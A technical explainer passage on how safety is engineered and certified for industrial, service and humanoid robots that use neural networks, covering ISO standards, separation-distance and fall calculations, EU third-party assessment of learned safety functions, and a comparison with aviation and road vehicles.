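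Industrial robots usually avoid the problem. The main standard, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including its tools and surroundings. An arm may use a neural network to decide how to pick up a box, but nobody has to prove that the network decides well, because simpler safety functions prevent a bad decision from seriously hurting anyone.

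The traditional safety function is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Where people and robots share a space, a scanner can watch for anyone who comes near. A simplified form of the required distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $t_r$ the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ the time the robot takes to stop and $d_s$ the distance it covers while stopping. The margin $C$ allows for measurement errors and for an arm that reaches past the scanner's beam. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds, stops in another 0.3 over a distance of 0.15 metres, and has a margin of 0.2, the distance is

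$$0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 \text{ metres}.$$

The result holds for any command the network might issue, as long as the speed limit, the scanner and the brakes work. An inspector can measure every quantity involved in an afternoon.

If a robot's job involves contact with people, the designer limits force and pressure. The technical specification that ISO folded into the new edition gives 140 newtons as the limit for a trapped hand, and twice that for a brief impact. The designer must also account for the tool, because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can cut someone if it holds a knife. This is why the 2025 edition applies the word "collaborative" to an application, not to a robot.

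Robot safety functions must often meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. This matches the range for safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Martin and colleagues list that range as $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent use. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults, but for software they rely on prescribed development methods, much as in aviation.

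### Robots that have to work among people

A service robot in a home or hospital can't keep a metre away from everyone, because it may have to hand someone a cup or help them stand. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people. It still uses limits on speed and force, but it also has to address harm from wrong autonomous decisions. In 2025, ISO was preparing a revision for service robots more generally.

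A robot can injure someone without exceeding any limit. It might hand a patient the wrong medicine, leave a walking frame out of reach or park in front of a fire exit. A force sensor can't detect such mistakes, so the developer has to restrict the robot's tasks or show that its decisions are reliable. Showing that a service robot's decisions are reliable requires the same kind of evidence as for an autonomous car, but the robot's developer usually has less recorded data about how people behave around the machine.

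Balancing robots create a more basic difficulty. Cutting the power to a robot arm makes it safe, since the brakes hold it in place. Cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall. If a 1.7-metre robot falls like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The fall takes about 1.2 seconds from a lean of five degrees, and a person who keeps walking towards the robot covers about 2 metres in that time. By the reasoning used for the arm, the robot would have to lose power while the person is still at least 3.7 metres away. Real robots bend at the joints, so these figures are rough, but keeping that distance would rule out most of the work companies want humanoids to do.

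The robot could kneel before it switches off, but then the software that keeps it balanced while kneeling becomes a safety function and has to be validated, which the design limit was supposed to avoid. On many humanoids that software is a learned controller. Showing by testing alone that it fails less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than three years with a hundred robots running day and night.

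ISO 25785-1, a working draft in 2025, is intended to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. Until such a standard is available, a manufacturer of humanoids can keep people out of the robot's area, as with a fenced industrial robot, or make its own argument that the robot is safe. Stress testing could support that argument by searching for the most likely combinations of slippery floor, shove and sensor error that make the robot fall. Contact between feet and floor is hard to simulate accurately, though, so engineers would have to reproduce many of the falls on a real machine.

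### When the safety function itself learns

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, so the network now performs the safety function. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will require third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and of machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves.

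The manufacturer can have a notified body examine the type or the individual machine, or approve a full quality system. For a built-in system, the requirement applies only to the part that performs the safety function. It doesn't cover a learned program that plans how to pick up boxes if a conventional scanner protects people. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep learned programs out of safety functions, and that incentive may improve safety more than the assessment itself.

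The term "self-evolving" is open to dispute. It clearly covers a network that keeps adapting in the factory, but arguably not one the manufacturer trained and froze, even though both are hard to verify for the same reasons. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems would have made the boundary clearer.

A notified body also needs requirements to assess against. IEC 61508 offers little help. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest integrity level and has no method for a person detector built with machine learning. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies uses of AI by role, such as making the safety decision or only helping engineers during development, and by how far existing methods can deal with the technology. A stress-testing tool that trains a neural network would be a development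 aid in this scheme. A technical specification with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was in preparation in 2025.

The numbers will be difficult for whoever has to apply it. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, and the camera system may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, it can miss no more than

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10} = 10^{-7}$$

of the approaches. This is the crosswalk limit again, and showing it by counting would take about 30 million approaches without a miss. An assessor could decide that the rate applies only to hardware faults and judge the network by its development process. The certificate would then state nothing about how often the network overlooks a person.

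### Evidence, limits or refusal

| Gap | Aircraft | Robots | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can measure such a low failure rate for the software | Evidence about the process: traceable requirements and code coverage | Design limits on speed, force and distance | Evidence in a safety case, with audits of the company |
| The simulator may be wrong | Flight tests and radar recordings, as for ACAS X | Direct measurement of stopping distance and contact force | Credibility checks and track tests |
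| A learned component makes a critical decision | Refusal at Levels A and B, under EASA's 2024 guidance | A conventional safety function, or third-party assessment in the EU | Approval if the safety case convinces the authority |
| Something unforeseen happens | Pilots and air traffic control can often still act | The machine stops, which is safe unless it has to balance | A minimal risk manoeuvre, then reports and corrections after the event |

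Aviation loses relatively little for now by refusing to certify learned systems for Level A functions, because airliners already fly safely with conventional software and two pilots. The same rule for cars would ban robotaxis, because no company has built one that can recognise pedestrians without machine learning. Makers of pilotless air taxis are in much the same position as robotaxi companies, but must meet aviation's rules.

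Design limits don't transfer well to cars either. A car that met the contact limits for a robot arm would be too slow to be useful as transport, and one that stopped whenever a person came within stopping distance would hardly move in a city. Design limits can still help with some vehicles. A delivery vehicle without passengers can be light and slow, which reduces the harm from each collision, so its developer doesn't have to prove as low a failure rate.
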